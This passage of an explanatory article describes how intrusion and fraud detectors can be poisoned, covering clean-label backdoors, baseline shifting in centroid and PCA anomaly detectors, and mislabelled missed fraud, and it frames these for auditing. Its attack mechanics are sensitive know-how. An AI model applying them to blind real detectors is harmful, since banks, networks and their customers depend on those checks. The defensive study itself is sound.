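# Poisoned intrusion and fraud detectors: how blind spots arise and how to audit for them

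## How detection models learn, and what a poisoned blind spot is

An intrusion detection system examines activity on a network or computer and raises an alert when it looks like an attack. A fraud detection system scores payments, insurance claims or accounts and flags the ones likely to be fraudulent. Engineers wrote the early rules for both by hand, and many systems still use handwritten rules. Most newer systems also learn from records of past activity, some of which attackers and fraudsters produce themselves.

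That dependence makes poisoning possible. Poisoning means influencing the training data or labels so that a model learns something the adversary wants. Crude poisoning wrecks the detector, and its owners notice. Subtler poisoning teaches the detector to let through one kind of attack or fraud while it works as before on nearly everything else. This creates a blind spot, which is a definable kind of attack or fraud that a detector lets through far more often than its overall detection rate suggests. Blind spots also arise without an adversary, for instance when a kind of attack never appeared in the training data, so finding one does not prove tampering.

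### An intrusion detector

Encryption hides the content of much of the traffic on a company network, so a detector there may work from summaries of connections, called flows. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some interval and share certain properties. These are normally the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. A metering program opens a record when a new combination of these properties appears, updates the record's counts as packets arrive, and closes it when the connection ends or no packets arrive for, say, 30 seconds.

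In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) studied detectors of this type using logs from the network monitor Zeek. Each log line recorded a connection's addresses, ports, protocol, start time, duration, packet and byte counts, and how it ended. They grouped the lines by internal machine, destination port and 30-second window. For each group, they computed totals and extremes and counted the distinct outside addresses the machine had contacted. Each group became one row of numbers for the model to classify.

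The model gives the row a score. If the score is above a threshold, the detector sends an alert to a security information and event management system (SIEM), the software in which analysts collect and compare alerts. An analyst checks each alert against other evidence and decides whether to block the traffic or isolate a machine. Some systems act without an analyst. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes an open-source detector that goes from packet capture to a firewall block in milliseconds.

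Two rates summarise how well such a detector works:

- Detection rate, also called recall = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks
- False positive rate = harmless events flagged ÷ all harmless events

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. The false positive rate needs to be very small because attacks are rare. In *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to the base-rate fallacy. Suppose 10 million harmless flows and 100 attack flows cross a network in a day. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate raises 95 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Teams therefore put a lot of effort into building models that raise fewer alerts, and a model that has learned to ignore one attack raises very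 slightly fewer.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here. Pekár and colleagues point out that if 99 flows in 100 are harmless, a model that labels every flow harmless scores 99%.

### A fraud detector

Card payments leave less time for a decision. *PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Visa's research arm and a university partner, reports 329 billion Visa-branded payment and cash transactions in fiscal 2025, including some that other networks processed. Visa's detectors have to score each authorization within a tight time limit. Much of the evidence lies outside the payment itself, in the card's spending history, the merchant's past behaviour and the location. A category of purchase that looks ordinary across the network can be abnormal in one place.

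The score then selects an action. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, sets out the usual arrangement with two thresholds, a lower one λ<sub>L</sub> and an upper one λ<sub>H</sub>. For a payment with score S:

- S ≤ λ<sub>L</sub>: approve
- λ<sub>L</sub> < S < λ<sub>H</sub>: send to an analyst
- S ≥ λ<sub>H</sub>: block

An adversary wants fraud to score in the approve region, below λ<sub>L</sub>. An analyst may catch a fraud that scores in the middle band, but one in the approve region goes through without review, and the bank learns of it only if a customer disputes the charge or a later investigation finds it.

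### Two ways of learning, and the training cycle

Detectors are either classifiers or anomaly detectors. A classifier learns from training records that each carry a label, a verdict such as benign or malicious, legitimate or fraudulent. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so it can in principle catch an attack that nobody has seen before. Poisoning can teach a classifier a hidden trigger, which is a pattern it associates with the harmless label, or shift an anomaly detector's baseline so that the adversary's activity counts as normal.

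Both families go through the same cycle of collecting data, labelling it where needed, training, deploying and retraining. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides this cycle into a training environment and an operating environment, with data from operation fed back into periodic training. For a detector, that data includes whatever outsiders sent it.

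The detector in *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* continuously writes logs that are used to train its later models. Each log carries an authentication code, which lets the owner check whether anyone altered the file afterwards, but not whether an attacker generated the traffic it records. Anyone who can send traffic past the sensor can therefore add rows to a future training set without breaking into anything.

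Correct labels for network traffic are hard to get, and often impossible to get in real time. Pekár and colleagues suggest sending the flows the model is least confident about, perhaps a few dozen a day, to a person or a slower, more reliable system. This helps with doubtful cases, but a well-made blind spot produces confident mistakes, which this method would not select.

Fraud labels come from investigations, disputes and chargebacks, and they arrive late. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating card-fraud investigations, describes investigators' findings returning to the detector as new rules or retraining data. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small fixed number of alerts each day, and investigating those alerts produces the new labelled transactions. The system combines two classifiers, one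 trained on transactions old enough for their true class to be reasonably certain, and the other on recent alerts that investigators have checked. The alerts a detector raises therefore determine part of what it learns next, and fraud it misses may never be labelled as fraud.

Before fully deploying a new model, a cautious team runs it alongside the old one without acting on its output, then lets it handle a fraction of the live traffic. Comparing the two models during this period can expose a broad failure, but a narrow one shows up only if the relevant attack occurs in that time or someone looks for it.

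*Retraining.* Networks gain new devices and protocols, and people change how they spend. Such changes in normal or malicious activity over time, without tampering, are called concept drift. Because of it, teams must keep updating their detectors with recent data. How quickly they do so varies. Fang and colleagues report that one release of a large industrial detector typically takes at least several months, because each needs integration and validation. Their own system refreshes records of card and merchant behaviour every week and uses them to adjust the score, while the main model stays fixed. An auditor who examined only the main model's releases would miss the new data that affects the final score every week.

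### Poisoning in the NIST taxonomy

The standard vocabulary comes from a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current edition appeared in March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks by the stage at which they occur. Evasion happens after deployment, when the adversary shapes an input so that an already trained model misjudges it. Poisoning happens during training, when the adversary inserts or changes training records, their labels, or sometimes the model's parameters or code. The difference matters for repair because poisoning, unlike evasion, changes the model, and its effects may remain after the adversary has stopped sending anything.

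The taxonomy then divides poisoning by its aim. Availability poisoning degrades the model indiscriminately until it is of little use. For instance, a spam filter can learn to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and start rejecting legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues consider this kind usually detectable because it sharply lowers precision, recall and the other standard measures.

Poisoning that opens a single gap is an integrity violation, and the taxonomy describes several forms:

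- *Targeted poisoning* changes the model's answer on a small number of chosen records.
- *Subpopulation poisoning*, a variant of it, affects a whole group of records that share certain features.
- *Backdoor poisoning* teaches the model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger is present. The adversary must influence the training data and later also put the trigger into the attack.

Any of these can leave a blind spot, which is a kind of attack that should raise an alert but does not. "Blind spot" is not a NIST term.

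The two aims can overlap. Under availability poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues include attacks on detectors that guard industrial control systems, but these attacks can also create blind spots. Operators often retrain such detectors on data from the running plant, and an adversary who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can cause real attacks to go undetected later.

Poisoning attacks also differ in how much control the adversary has over labels. In label flipping, the adversary changes the labels, so that a record of malicious traffic enters the training data marked as benign. In clean-label poisoning, the adversary can add or alter records but cannot change the labels they receive. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus engines assign its label.

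Clean-label poisoning is the more realistic worry for most detectors. Severi and colleagues argue that companies will increasingly vet their training code and distrust outside suppliers' models, but that adversaries will still be able to plant data. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records than backdoors with altered labels, but in their experiments on network traffic, some attacks worked with as little as 0.1% of the training data poisoned.

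Control over labels is separate from the aim of the attack, so NIST's index lists clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity. Kiribuchi and colleagues find such overlaps confusing for practitioners and merge five of the NIST classes into one, "data poisoning". That is simpler for a first risk assessment, but for an audit it is still useful to distinguish attacks by aim, because the aim determines whether the ordinary performance report is likely to show signs of the attack.

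It is hard to know how often poisoning happens outside laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues call it difficult to mount in the real world and list a few documented cases. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would pass. On VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which caused that family to be misclassified. Both systems updated continuously on new samples, as many intrusion and fraud detectors do in some form. But the list includes no network intrusion or payment-fraud detectors, so the evidence that those can be poisoned comes mainly from experiments.

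### How an overall score can stay normal

Suppose a detector catches 9,500 of the 10,000 attacks in its test set, including 19 of the 20 that follow one particular pattern. After retraining on poisoned data, it misses all 20, while its other results stay the same.

| | Attacks caught | Overall detection rate | Detection rate on the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 9,500 of 10,000 | 95.0% | 19 of 20 (95%) |
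| After poisoning | 9,481 of 10,000 | 94.81% | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| After poisoning, pattern absent from the test set | 9,481 of 9,980 | 95.0% | not measured |

The detector now misses every attack that fits the pattern, but its overall detection rate has dropped by just 0.19 percentage points. Testing on a fresh sample of 10,000 attacks would typically move a 95% rate by about 0.22 points by chance, so few teams would investigate. If the test set contains no example of the pattern, the rate stays at 95.0%. The false positive rate doesn't change in either case, because the detector classifies every harmless event as it did before.

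El Mahdaouy and colleagues recommend reporting performance for each attack type alongside the overall measures. This helps, but how much it reveals depends on how narrowly the types are defined. Suppose the 20 attacks belong to a category of 2,000 that the detector previously caught 95% of the time. Missing all 20 lowers the category's rate to 94.05%, a noticeable drop but one that is easy to attribute to drift. If the 20 are grouped by themselves, the failure is clear. Even three misses in a row would occur only about once in 8,000 tries if the true detection rate were 95% and the misses were independent. A handful of examples is therefore enough to expose the gap if someone knows which ones to group.

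The pattern's small share in the test set, 20 in 10,000, is also a poor measure of the damage because it reflects how often attackers used the pattern in the past. An adversary who has created or found the gap can send every later attack through it.

### The order of an audit

An audit therefore starts by asking who could have added or changed training records or influenced their labels, and when. The answers narrow down which kinds of attack or fraud to test the detector on, one kind at a time. A confirmed gap justifies inspecting the model to learn which features drive the wrong verdict and whether poisoning or ordinary error better explains it. Repair comes after inspection, because removing records before the cause is understood can destroy the evidence and leave the gap open. The last step is to control retraining, since the next training run could otherwise draw on the same sources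 and reopen the gap.

When an incident prompts the audit, the team already knows the gap and works backwards from the missed attack to the training records that caused the miss. The later steps stay in the same order.

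## How poisoned traffic makes an intrusion detector miss attacks

Poisoned traffic can make an intrusion detector miss attacks by teaching it a backdoor, if it is a classifier, or by shifting its baseline, if it is an anomaly detector.

### How a classifier learns a backdoor

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows the mechanism. The model multiplies each feature of a flow by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability:

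P(attack) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>)

Suppose the features of a certain attack add up to a score of +4, and those of a typical harmless flow add up to −4. Suppose also that some flows in the training data had a marker, a property that doesn't affect whether traffic is malicious. The marker appeared only on records labelled benign, and the model learned a weight of −7 for it.

| Flow | Score | Probability of attack |
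|---|---|---|
| Attack | +4 | 0.98 |
| Attack with the marker | +4 − 7 = −3 | 0.05 |
| Harmless flow | −4 | 0.02 |
| Harmless flow with the marker | −4 − 7 = −11 | below 0.0001 |

Flows without the marker get the scores they would have had anyway, so a test on ordinary traffic gives normal results.

Ordinary training can produce a weight like −7. Each training step lowers the marker's weight if the sum of P − y over all records with the marker is positive, and raises it if the sum is negative, where y is 1 for a record labelled malicious and 0 for one labelled benign. Every marked record here has y = 0, so the sum is always positive and the weight keeps falling until training ends or a penalty on large weights stops it. The training data has no malicious records with the marker, which would push the weight back up.

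Decision trees and neural networks don't keep one weight per feature in this way, but they can learn the same association.

### Why clean labels make poisoning harder

The same sum shows why poisoning is easier for an adversary who can flip labels. Suppose the adversary adds the marker to a record of the attack and gets it labelled benign. The model initially gives that record a 0.98 probability of being an attack, when the target is 0. The error is large, and only the marker distinguishes the record from correctly labelled attacks, so training applies much of the correction to the marker.

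In clean-label poisoning, the marked record is traffic that looks harmless. The model already gives it only a 0.02 probability of being an attack, so there is hardly any error to correct. At the start of training, such a record therefore changes the marker's weight about 55 times less than the mislabelled attack does.

A clean-label attack therefore has to use features that the model already weighs heavily. Unusual values in those features make a harmless record look suspicious to the model, so training has a large error to correct. When Severi and colleagues picked features at random instead, the attack sometimes worked but did worse overall. Estimating which features mattered from a small sample of traffic worked about as well, on average, as repeatedly querying the detector, so a defender can't count on suspicious queries as a warning.

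An adversary who can only send traffic can't write rows into the training table directly. In the experiments by Severi and colleagues, the adversary could add connections to those summarised in a row, but could not change or remove existing ones. Added connections can raise a total or lower a minimum, but they can't reduce a total.

The added connections also have to follow the protocol. Packets have size limits, services use particular ports, and the number of bytes depends on the number of packets. An attacker therefore can't use some combinations of feature values that would fool the model, because no machine could send traffic with those values.

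### Experiments on flow classifiers

Severi and colleagues tested whether poisoning could work within these limits, using three public datasets. The main one, from the CTU-13 collection, holds about nine million connections from a university network. A small share of them came from the Neris botnet, a group of infected machines under remote control. The second dataset contains traffic from machines infected with the Zeus and Ares malware. The third contains ordinary application traffic, and there the adversary tried to pass off video as file transfer or chat, as someone might to get around a company ban on video.

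They trained gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and a feed-forward neural network. On CTU-13, both clean models were 99.9% accurate, with F1 scores of 0.96 for the trees and 0.93 for the network. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alerts that are real.

The researchers then poisoned the training data and added the trigger to 200 test records that a clean model had classified correctly. The attack success rate is the share of these records that the poisoned model classifies as benign. Against the trees, this rate reached 70% with 0.1% of the training rows poisoned and 95% with 1% poisoned. Results varied considerably between runs, partly because the triggers differed in size. The neural network was generally harder to poison. The other datasets gave broadly similar results, although the chat-and-video training set was so small that 0.1%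 of it would have been a single row.

Clean performance changed little. The average change in F1 was below 0.037 on CTU-13 and between 0.002 and 0.046 on the other datasets. A drop near the top of that range, such as from 0.96 to 0.92 after retraining, would still give a team reason to investigate, though the team might blame newer data.

The adversary also wants the poisoned traffic to escape notice, but hiding it usually makes the attack less effective. Triggers with more connections tended to succeed more often. A cut-down trigger still succeeded over 80% of the time against the trees once 0.5% of the data was poisoned, but it succeeded only about 40% of the time against the neural network, compared with about 70% for the full version. A third version, generated to resemble normal traffic, was even smaller and succeeded over 70% of the time against the network. Severi and colleagues caution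 that this version could include connections that are impossible under TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic.

Two checks on the training data did poorly. Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detection algorithm, scored between 0.045 and 0.099 on a measure of precision and recall with a maximum of 1. Random guessing scores about 0.01 when 1% of records are poisoned, so the algorithm did better than chance, but not nearly well enough to clean a dataset.

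The other check compared each log field in the poisoned training data with the same field in the clean version. On average, the two versions differed less than normal traffic differed between the training and test periods, which is unsurprising because 99% of their rows were the same. This suggests that a drift monitor that compares whole datasets would probably miss poisoning on this scale.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the detector represented traffic. In one experiment, the features came from an auto-encoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. With these features, poisoning 1% of the data succeeded only 6.6% of the time, and poisoning 10% succeeded 63.4% of the time. The trigger also had to fill 50 of the 100 connections in each block that the model examined. Severi and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the auto-encoder's training,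 which aims for accurate reconstruction and doesn't use labels.

The adversary in the CTU-13 experiments also designed the trigger using traffic from the same network and period as the test data. Severi and colleagues split the last capture period, using 85% of it for testing and giving the adversary the other 15%. An outsider with older data, or data from another network, might be less successful.

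### Poisoning at the level of packets

Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *PCAP-Backdoor*, tested whether an adversary could plant a backdoor in a detector by changing the recorded packets from which its flow features are computed. The adversary supplies only benign traffic, in most experiments from a single device, and has no control over labels. They know which features the detector uses but nothing about the model's design. The defender gets attack examples from a trusted source. This would fit a company that records normal traffic from its own devices, one of which an intruder controls, and obtains attack samples elsewhere.

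The data came from a small industrial control system and a network of nine internet-connected devices. The detector computed up to 115 statistics on the size and timing of recent packets. Extra packets shift these statistics, so the adversary doesn't need access to the software that calculates them.

| Attack | Success rate with 2% of training data poisoned | Share of labels to flip for 100% success without a trigger |
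|---|---|---|
| Flooding an industrial controller (Modbus) | 98% | 60% |
| Flooding with ping messages (ICMP) | 97% | 35% |
| Wiretapping | 95% | 35% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input) | 92% | 15% |
| Man-in-the-middle | 78% | 40% |
| Mirai botnet | 39% | 80% |

The two poisoning methods in the table have different goals, so the table doesn't show that clean-label poisoning is easier than flipping labels, although it may seem to. Flipping labels without a trigger has to make the model miss every instance of the attack, while the clean-label backdoor only has to work when the trigger is present. A fairer comparison would combine flipped labels with a trigger, which should need fewer poisoned records than the clean-label method.

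The success rates may also overstate what poisoning contributed. They count every attack carrying the trigger that got past the poisoned model, including any that a clean model would also have missed. Adding packets to an attack changes its statistics, and this change alone can sometimes hide the attack from a clean model. That is evasion, which doesn't create a flaw in the model.

The result for Mirai was much weaker. Chathoth and Lee think this is because the Mirai dataset was small and spread over many devices, so one device contributed few packets. If they are right, both the adversary's share of the relevant traffic and the skill of the attack matter, and a dataset that draws on many sources gives some protection.

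The backdoor otherwise transferred well. It was planted in training through one device's benign traffic, but it also hid malicious traffic that came from other devices. On the fuzzing data, with 10% of the training set poisoned, it worked against neural networks of several sizes and types, and they all stayed at least 99% accurate on traffic without the trigger. It also worked with every set of features tried, and worked best with those based on packet size.

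Chathoth and Lee then looked for the backdoor with activation clustering, which groups records by the internal signals they produce in a neural network. Attacks with the trigger were scattered across the groups, although they should have formed their own group if the model recognised them as a separate kind of benign traffic.

### Moving the baseline of an anomaly detector

Many anomaly detectors have no labels, so they can't learn a backdoor of this kind, but they are vulnerable because they learn from whatever they accept as normal. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) worked out how far an adversary can exploit this in one of the simplest designs.

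A centroid detector treats each event as a point in a space of features. It keeps the average c of n training points and flags any event that lies more than a fixed distance r from that average. If a new event x<sub>i</sub> falls within the distance, the detector adds it to the training set and drops an older point x<sub>old</sub>:

c<sub>i+1</sub> = c<sub>i</sub> + (1/n)(x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>old</sub>)

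The easiest version to analyse subtracts the current centre c<sub>i</sub> in place of x<sub>old</sub>. An accepted event lies at most r from the centre, so each update moves the centre by at most r/n. Let D<sub>i</sub> be the distance the centre has moved towards the adversary's intended attack after i adversarial events, measured in multiples of r. If the adversary supplies all the new events, then at most

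D<sub>i</sub> = i/n

The detector treats an attack as normal once the centre has moved far enough to bring it inside the boundary. The adversary can move the centre this far without raising an alert.

If the detector never drops old points, each new one has less effect on the centre, and the limit becomes D<sub>i</sub> ≤ ln(1 + i/n). Moving the centre by three times r takes 3,000 adversarial events in a detector that keeps 1,000 points, but at least 19,000 in one that started with 1,000 and keeps everything. However, keeping every point also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to legitimate changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

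Adversaries rarely supply all the traffic. Let ν be their share of it. Harmless events pull the centre back towards where it started, and they pull harder the further it has moved. In units of r/n, an adversarial event moves the centre forward by at most 1, while a harmless one pulls it back by D on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives a limit on the average displacement:

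D ≤ ν ÷ (1 − ν)

An adversary who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.05r on average, however long the poisoning lasts. This limit rises to 0.25r with 20% of the traffic and to r with half.

The bound allows for an adversary who knows the detector's exact state, which is a sensible worst case. It assumes that the initial training data was clean, that r stays fixed, and that harmless traffic keeps the same average and is always accepted. The assumption that harmless traffic is always accepted fails once the centre has moved far enough to leave some harmless events outside the boundary. The detector then rejects those events, and they stop pulling the centre back.

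Kloft and Laskov therefore propose a cap on the false positive rate, α. If the rate goes above the cap, the detector stops learning or returns to a safe earlier state. Under a further symmetry assumption about harmless traffic, the limit on average displacement becomes

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) ÷ ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an adversary with 5% of the traffic and a cap of 0.5%, this is 0.058, compared with 0.053 under the simpler bound. The assumption that harmless traffic stays the same on average is harder to drop, since detectors update because traffic changes.

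Kloft and Laskov tested the theory with 20 real exploits and ten days of web requests recorded at a Fraunhofer research institute. They calculated that an adversary would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the training traffic, depending on how far the exploit lay outside the boundary. Simulations closely matched these calculations. For the most distant exploit, poisoning failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

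Supplying that much traffic to a busy website would be expensive and conspicuous. But only the adversary's share of the data behind a particular baseline matters. If a detector keeps a separate baseline for each machine, an intruder who controls one machine may supply nearly all of the data for that machine's baseline. The low limits for small values of ν would then offer little protection.

### Gradual poisoning of a backbone detector

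In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a more elaborate detector, designed to spot denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, as they cross an internet provider's backbone. The detector measures the traffic volume on every link at regular intervals. Volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The detector finds these patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the directions in which the measurements vary most.

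The detector treats variation along the main directions as normal and calls whatever is left over the residual, y<sub>a</sub>. It raises an alert when the squared size of the residual exceeds a threshold Q:

‖y<sub>a</sub>‖² > Q

An adversary can exploit a PCA detector's reliance on variance by adding traffic that fluctuates along one route. This increases the variance along that route, and PCA turns its normal directions towards it. When a flood later follows the same route, the detector counts much of it as normal variation, so the residual can stay below the threshold.

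Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 sites and 144 routes between them. They trained the detector on one week of traffic, then simulated a flood on every route in every five-minute interval of the next week. The clean detector missed 3.67% of the floods. An adversary who could see the current traffic on one link raised the miss rate to 28% by adding traffic that increased average volumes on the affected links by 10%.

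They also modelled an adversary who knew the volume on every link, including future volumes. The miss rate then rose to 38% with 10% extra traffic and to about 90% with 30%. They consider such knowledge unrealistic and used the case to find the limits of the method. In an earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) found that letting the detector use more principal components did not help.

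Operators retrain this type of detector regularly, often every week, and leave out any traffic that the previous version flagged. This keeps sudden increases in poisoned traffic out of the training data, but slow increases get through, and each new model then tolerates a little more than the last. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a Boiling Frog attack. When the adversary increased traffic on the targeted links by 5% a week, the miss rate reached 50% after three weeks, and the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic. At 15% a week, the miss rate passed 70% in the same time. The detector rejected much more of the added traffic at first, but after about a month the poison it had accepted lowered its rejection rate to that of the slower attacks.

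Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, not far below the increase of about 18% that the adversary needed to reach the same miss rate in a single week. Spreading the poisoning out required almost as much added traffic by the end, but it kept each week's increase small.

The results over several weeks come from simulated traffic because the real Abilene data changed so much from week to week that the PCA detector didn't work consistently even without poisoning. Rubinstein and colleagues kept the simulated traffic stable to give the detector an easy case, so its failure there is a bad sign. It is still unknown how quickly the same attack would succeed when traffic changes as it does in a real network.

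Their proposed defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values can't change much. This is the median distance of the values from their median, multiplied by 1.486 to make it comparable with the standard deviation. For readings of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1.5. If the last reading becomes 60, the standard deviation rises to 22.6, but the median absolute deviation is still 1.5.

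ANTIDOTE uses an approximate search method called PCA-GRID to look for the directions in which this measure is largest. It also sets the alert threshold from medians. The original threshold was based on a normal distribution of residuals, but large residuals turned out to be more common than they would be under that distribution, so ANTIDOTE uses a Laplace distribution, which gives them a higher probability.

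In one illustration with 35% poisoning, ordinary PCA shifted sharply towards the targeted route, while PCA-GRID shifted noticeably less. Rubinstein and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE reduced evasion on nearly all routes and rejected more of the poisoned training data. Without poisoning, it performed about as well as the original detector. A median-based measure can still shift if the adversary controls enough of the data, so the method makes poisoning harder but does not rule it out.

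### Narrow gaps and broad ones

A backdoored classifier misses attacks that contain a particular trigger pattern, so other attackers benefit only if they learn the pattern or happen to produce it. But attacks that partly resemble the trigger may also get through, because clean-label poisoning changes how the model treats features it uses for other decisions. This could account for some of the change in F1 that Severi and colleagues measured.

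Poisoning an anomaly detector makes it less sensitive to all traffic changes in a particular direction. In a backbone network, floods on the poisoned route become harder to detect, no matter who sends them, even if they have no special pattern. Attacks that look very different may still raise alerts, so the average detection rate over the whole network can hide the damage. If the team tests the detector with known attacks on one route at a time, it should find the damage without having to guess a trigger.

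False alarms can also give a clue to poisoning, but they may rise or fall. When a centroid detector's boundary shifts towards an attack, some harmless traffic on the opposite side ends up outside it, so false alarms tend to rise. This is why Kloft and Laskov's cap works. In the PCA detector, both false alarms and the detection rate fell as poisoning increased. A team that watched only for a rise in false alarms would have mistaken this for an improvement.

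## How missed fraud teaches a fraud detector to miss more

A fraud detector can learn from wrong labels even if nobody tampers with its database. When it approves a fraudulent payment and the customer never complains, the payment enters the training data labelled as legitimate. The next version of the model learns from it as an example of normal behaviour.

### How a missed fraud becomes a wrong label

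Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a card-fraud system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. Security checks and fixed rules first refuse payments that are clearly bad. Further rules and a trained model then score the authorized payments, and the riskiest ones raise alerts. Investigators have time for only a few alerts a day. They call the cardholder, label the payment genuine or fraudulent, and typically check the card's other recent payments too. Payments that investigators don't check get their labels in other ways:

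| What happens to the payment | Label it gets | When |
|---|---|---|
| An investigator checks it | Genuine or fraudulent, after contact with the cardholder | Soon after the payment |
| Nobody checks it, but the cardholder disputes it | Fraudulent | Days or weeks later |
| Nobody checks or disputes it | Genuine by default | After a set wait, such as a month |

The last row covers the vast majority of payments.

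Even frauds that are eventually discovered take time to find. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how long one real system took to block a card after the first fraud on it. It blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour and 30% within a day. It blocked most of the rest within a week to ten days, though some cardholders reported frauds weeks later. These figures don't include frauds that nobody ever notices.

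Suppose a million payments include 2,000 frauds, a rate of 0.2%, which is about what Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found in their data. The detector catches 1,200 of them, cardholders report another 500, and nobody reports the remaining 300. The team knows of only 1,700 frauds, so it calculates a detection rate of 1,200 ÷ 1,700, or 71%. The true rate is 1,200 ÷ 2,000, or 60%, because the team's count leaves out the 300 unreported frauds.

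The training data now contains 300 frauds labelled genuine, among more than 998,000 payments with that label. They would have little effect if they were spread evenly, but suppose they all follow one pattern, which they share with 20 known frauds and 680 genuine payments. Of these 1,000 payments, 32% are fraudulent but only 2% are labelled as fraud. A model that fitted its labels perfectly would give them a 2% probability of fraud, which may be too low to raise an alert. If the 20 known frauds were found through alerts, the next version of the model may miss frauds like those too, and the labelled rate would then fall further.

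When a missed fraud is labeled legitimate, most of the harm comes from the correction the model never gets, though the wrong label also does some damage. Under the training rule for logistic regression, set out earlier, each record pushes the model in proportion to P − y, the difference between the predicted probability and the label. Suppose the model gave a missed fraud a 10% probability of being fraud. The correct label would push the scores of similar payments up with a force of 0.9, whereas the wrong label pushes them down with a force of 0.1.

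All of this can happen without an adversary, but an adversary who finds a kind of fraud that goes undetected can repeat it, and each success adds another wrong label. This is a form of clean-label poisoning, but the poisoned records are real frauds that the bank's own procedure mislabels, whereas the network experiments used harmless traffic.

### Selective labels

Statisticians call a broader version of this the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term from a 2017 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit another crime only if the judge releases that defendant. The data available to train a model therefore covers only the defendants whom judges chose to release. *From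 Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists medical testing, hiring, lending and financial auditing as other areas with the same problem.

Retraining makes the problem worse because the model itself picks the cases it will learn from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) writes this as a simple rule. A model with parameters θ gives case x a score f<sub>θ</sub>(x), and the decision-maker sees the true outcome only if

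f<sub>θ</sub>(x) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold. In lending, a high score means that the bank grants the loan and finds out whether the borrower repays. In fraud detection, it means that an investigator looks at the payment.

Unlike fraud teams, lenders can see which outcomes are missing from their data, because a refused applicant's record has none. The card system's default rule fills in missing labels with "genuine", so missed fraud gets a wrong label that looks like all the others.

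Waiting longer helps with late labels but not with selective ones. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes the two cases. If neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model or the true label, performance measured on the verified cases is only out of date. If the model's decisions affect which labels arrive, it is biased. A fraud team usually has both problems. Waiting longer before applying the default rule would catch more of the late disputes, but it would also make the training data older and would do nothing about frauds that nobody reports.

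Investigating more claims may not help either if investigators always pick those with the highest scores. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, shows that this policy can lead to inconsistent learning, in which the model's estimates may never settle on the truth however many claims investigators check. The policy is natural for an insurer that wants to recover money today, but it provides little information about claims the model already scores as low risk. The proposed remedy is to add some randomness to the selection. However, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect card fraud investigators to ignore similar requests to check payments that look genuine, since each check takes time away from a probable fraud.

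Their own method averages the scores of two classifiers, like the system described earlier that pairs recent findings with older labels. It can't recover a missed fraud, because that fraud is absent from the recent findings and labelled genuine in the older data.

### A simulated attack on bank transfers

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) tested what an adversary could gain from this kind of labelling. They used real transfers from an Italian bank. Experts had checked the main datasets and found only legitimate transfers, so the researchers added a few real frauds and synthetic ones generated with a procedure that banking specialists had validated. The dataset for the attack covered October 2014 to February 2015 and held about 476,000 transfers by 58,500 customers. About 1% of the transfers were fraudulent.

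Paladini and colleagues built six detectors. Five used standard methods: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees). The sixth, a variant of an active-learning system, combined the random forest with an auto-encoder. Before the attack, all six caught more than 90% of the frauds in the test data, but they also flagged between 4% and 9% of legitimate transfers. Few banks could investigate that many alerts. The researchers argue that detectors flagging transfers this readily are the hardest kind to attack, which makes the test demanding for the adversary.

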